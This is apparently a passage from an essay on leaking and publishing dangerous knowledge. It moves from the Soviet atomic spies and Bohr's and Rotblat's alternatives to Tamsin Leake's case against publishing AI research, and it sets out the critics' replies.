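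The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If he is right, Fuchs, Hall and the others gave Stalin the bomb perhaps two years early. Some historians think having the bomb made him more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Near the end of his life, Hall suggested that breaking the American monopoly may have prevented the United States from using atomic weapons against China. The stakes were extremely high, but neither claim can be tested, and after more than seven decades people still disagree about whether the disclosure did good or harm. Hall, who was 19 in 1944, could not have known which it would do, and he later admitted that he had been immature and far too sure of himself.

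Even someone who shared Hall's fear of a monopoly had other options. Niels Bohr, an eminent physicist connected with the project, urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell Stalin that the bomb existed, without explaining how to make it, so that the three countries could agree on controls. Both leaders refused, and Churchill considered having him locked up. Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos late that year, once he believed that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and he gave nothing to the Soviets. Neither man prevented an arms race, but both acted on their concerns without giving a dictator a weapon design.

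Delmas distinguishes whistleblowers, who challenge how the state uses its power, from traitors and spies, who attack the institutions that protect it. Fuchs and Hall disclosed nothing to the public, so citizens had nothing to debate. An engineer who publishes an AI training method acts more openly, but a hostile government can download it as easily as anyone else, so the practical result may be the same.

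### The case for publishing nothing

Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, has a similar fear of catastrophe but reaches almost the opposite conclusion to the stakes argument. In 2024 Leake urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether, including ideas from safety research, such as ways to understand what happens inside a model. Leake argued that the people trying to make AI more powerful outnumber those trying to make it safe and have far more money, so a new idea will usually help the first group more. Leake said researchers should share such ideas privately with people they trust or, failing that, keep them to themselves.

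Leake rejects the excuses that an idea is too minor to matter or that it is already public. Many small contributions add up, and drawing attention to a published idea helps it spread. Labeling an idea as dangerous doesn't help either, since this tells readers it is powerful.

Other researchers replied that this would do more harm than good. They argued that people need to discuss how AI works to make it safe, and that they think badly when they are afraid to speak. They also argued that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps the leading laboratories, because plausible ideas are plentiful but knowledge of which ones work is scarce.

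This reply is persuasive for an amateur or an academic with a clever suggestion. It doesn't help someone who wants to leak from inside a leading laboratory, because that person knows which ideas work, and the company may have spent millions of dollars finding out. So Leake's critics could reject the general rule and still agree that insiders shouldn't publish their employers' methods.

Leake would still allow people to argue that building more powerful AI is a mistake. But even complete silence about the research can reveal that it is happening. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.
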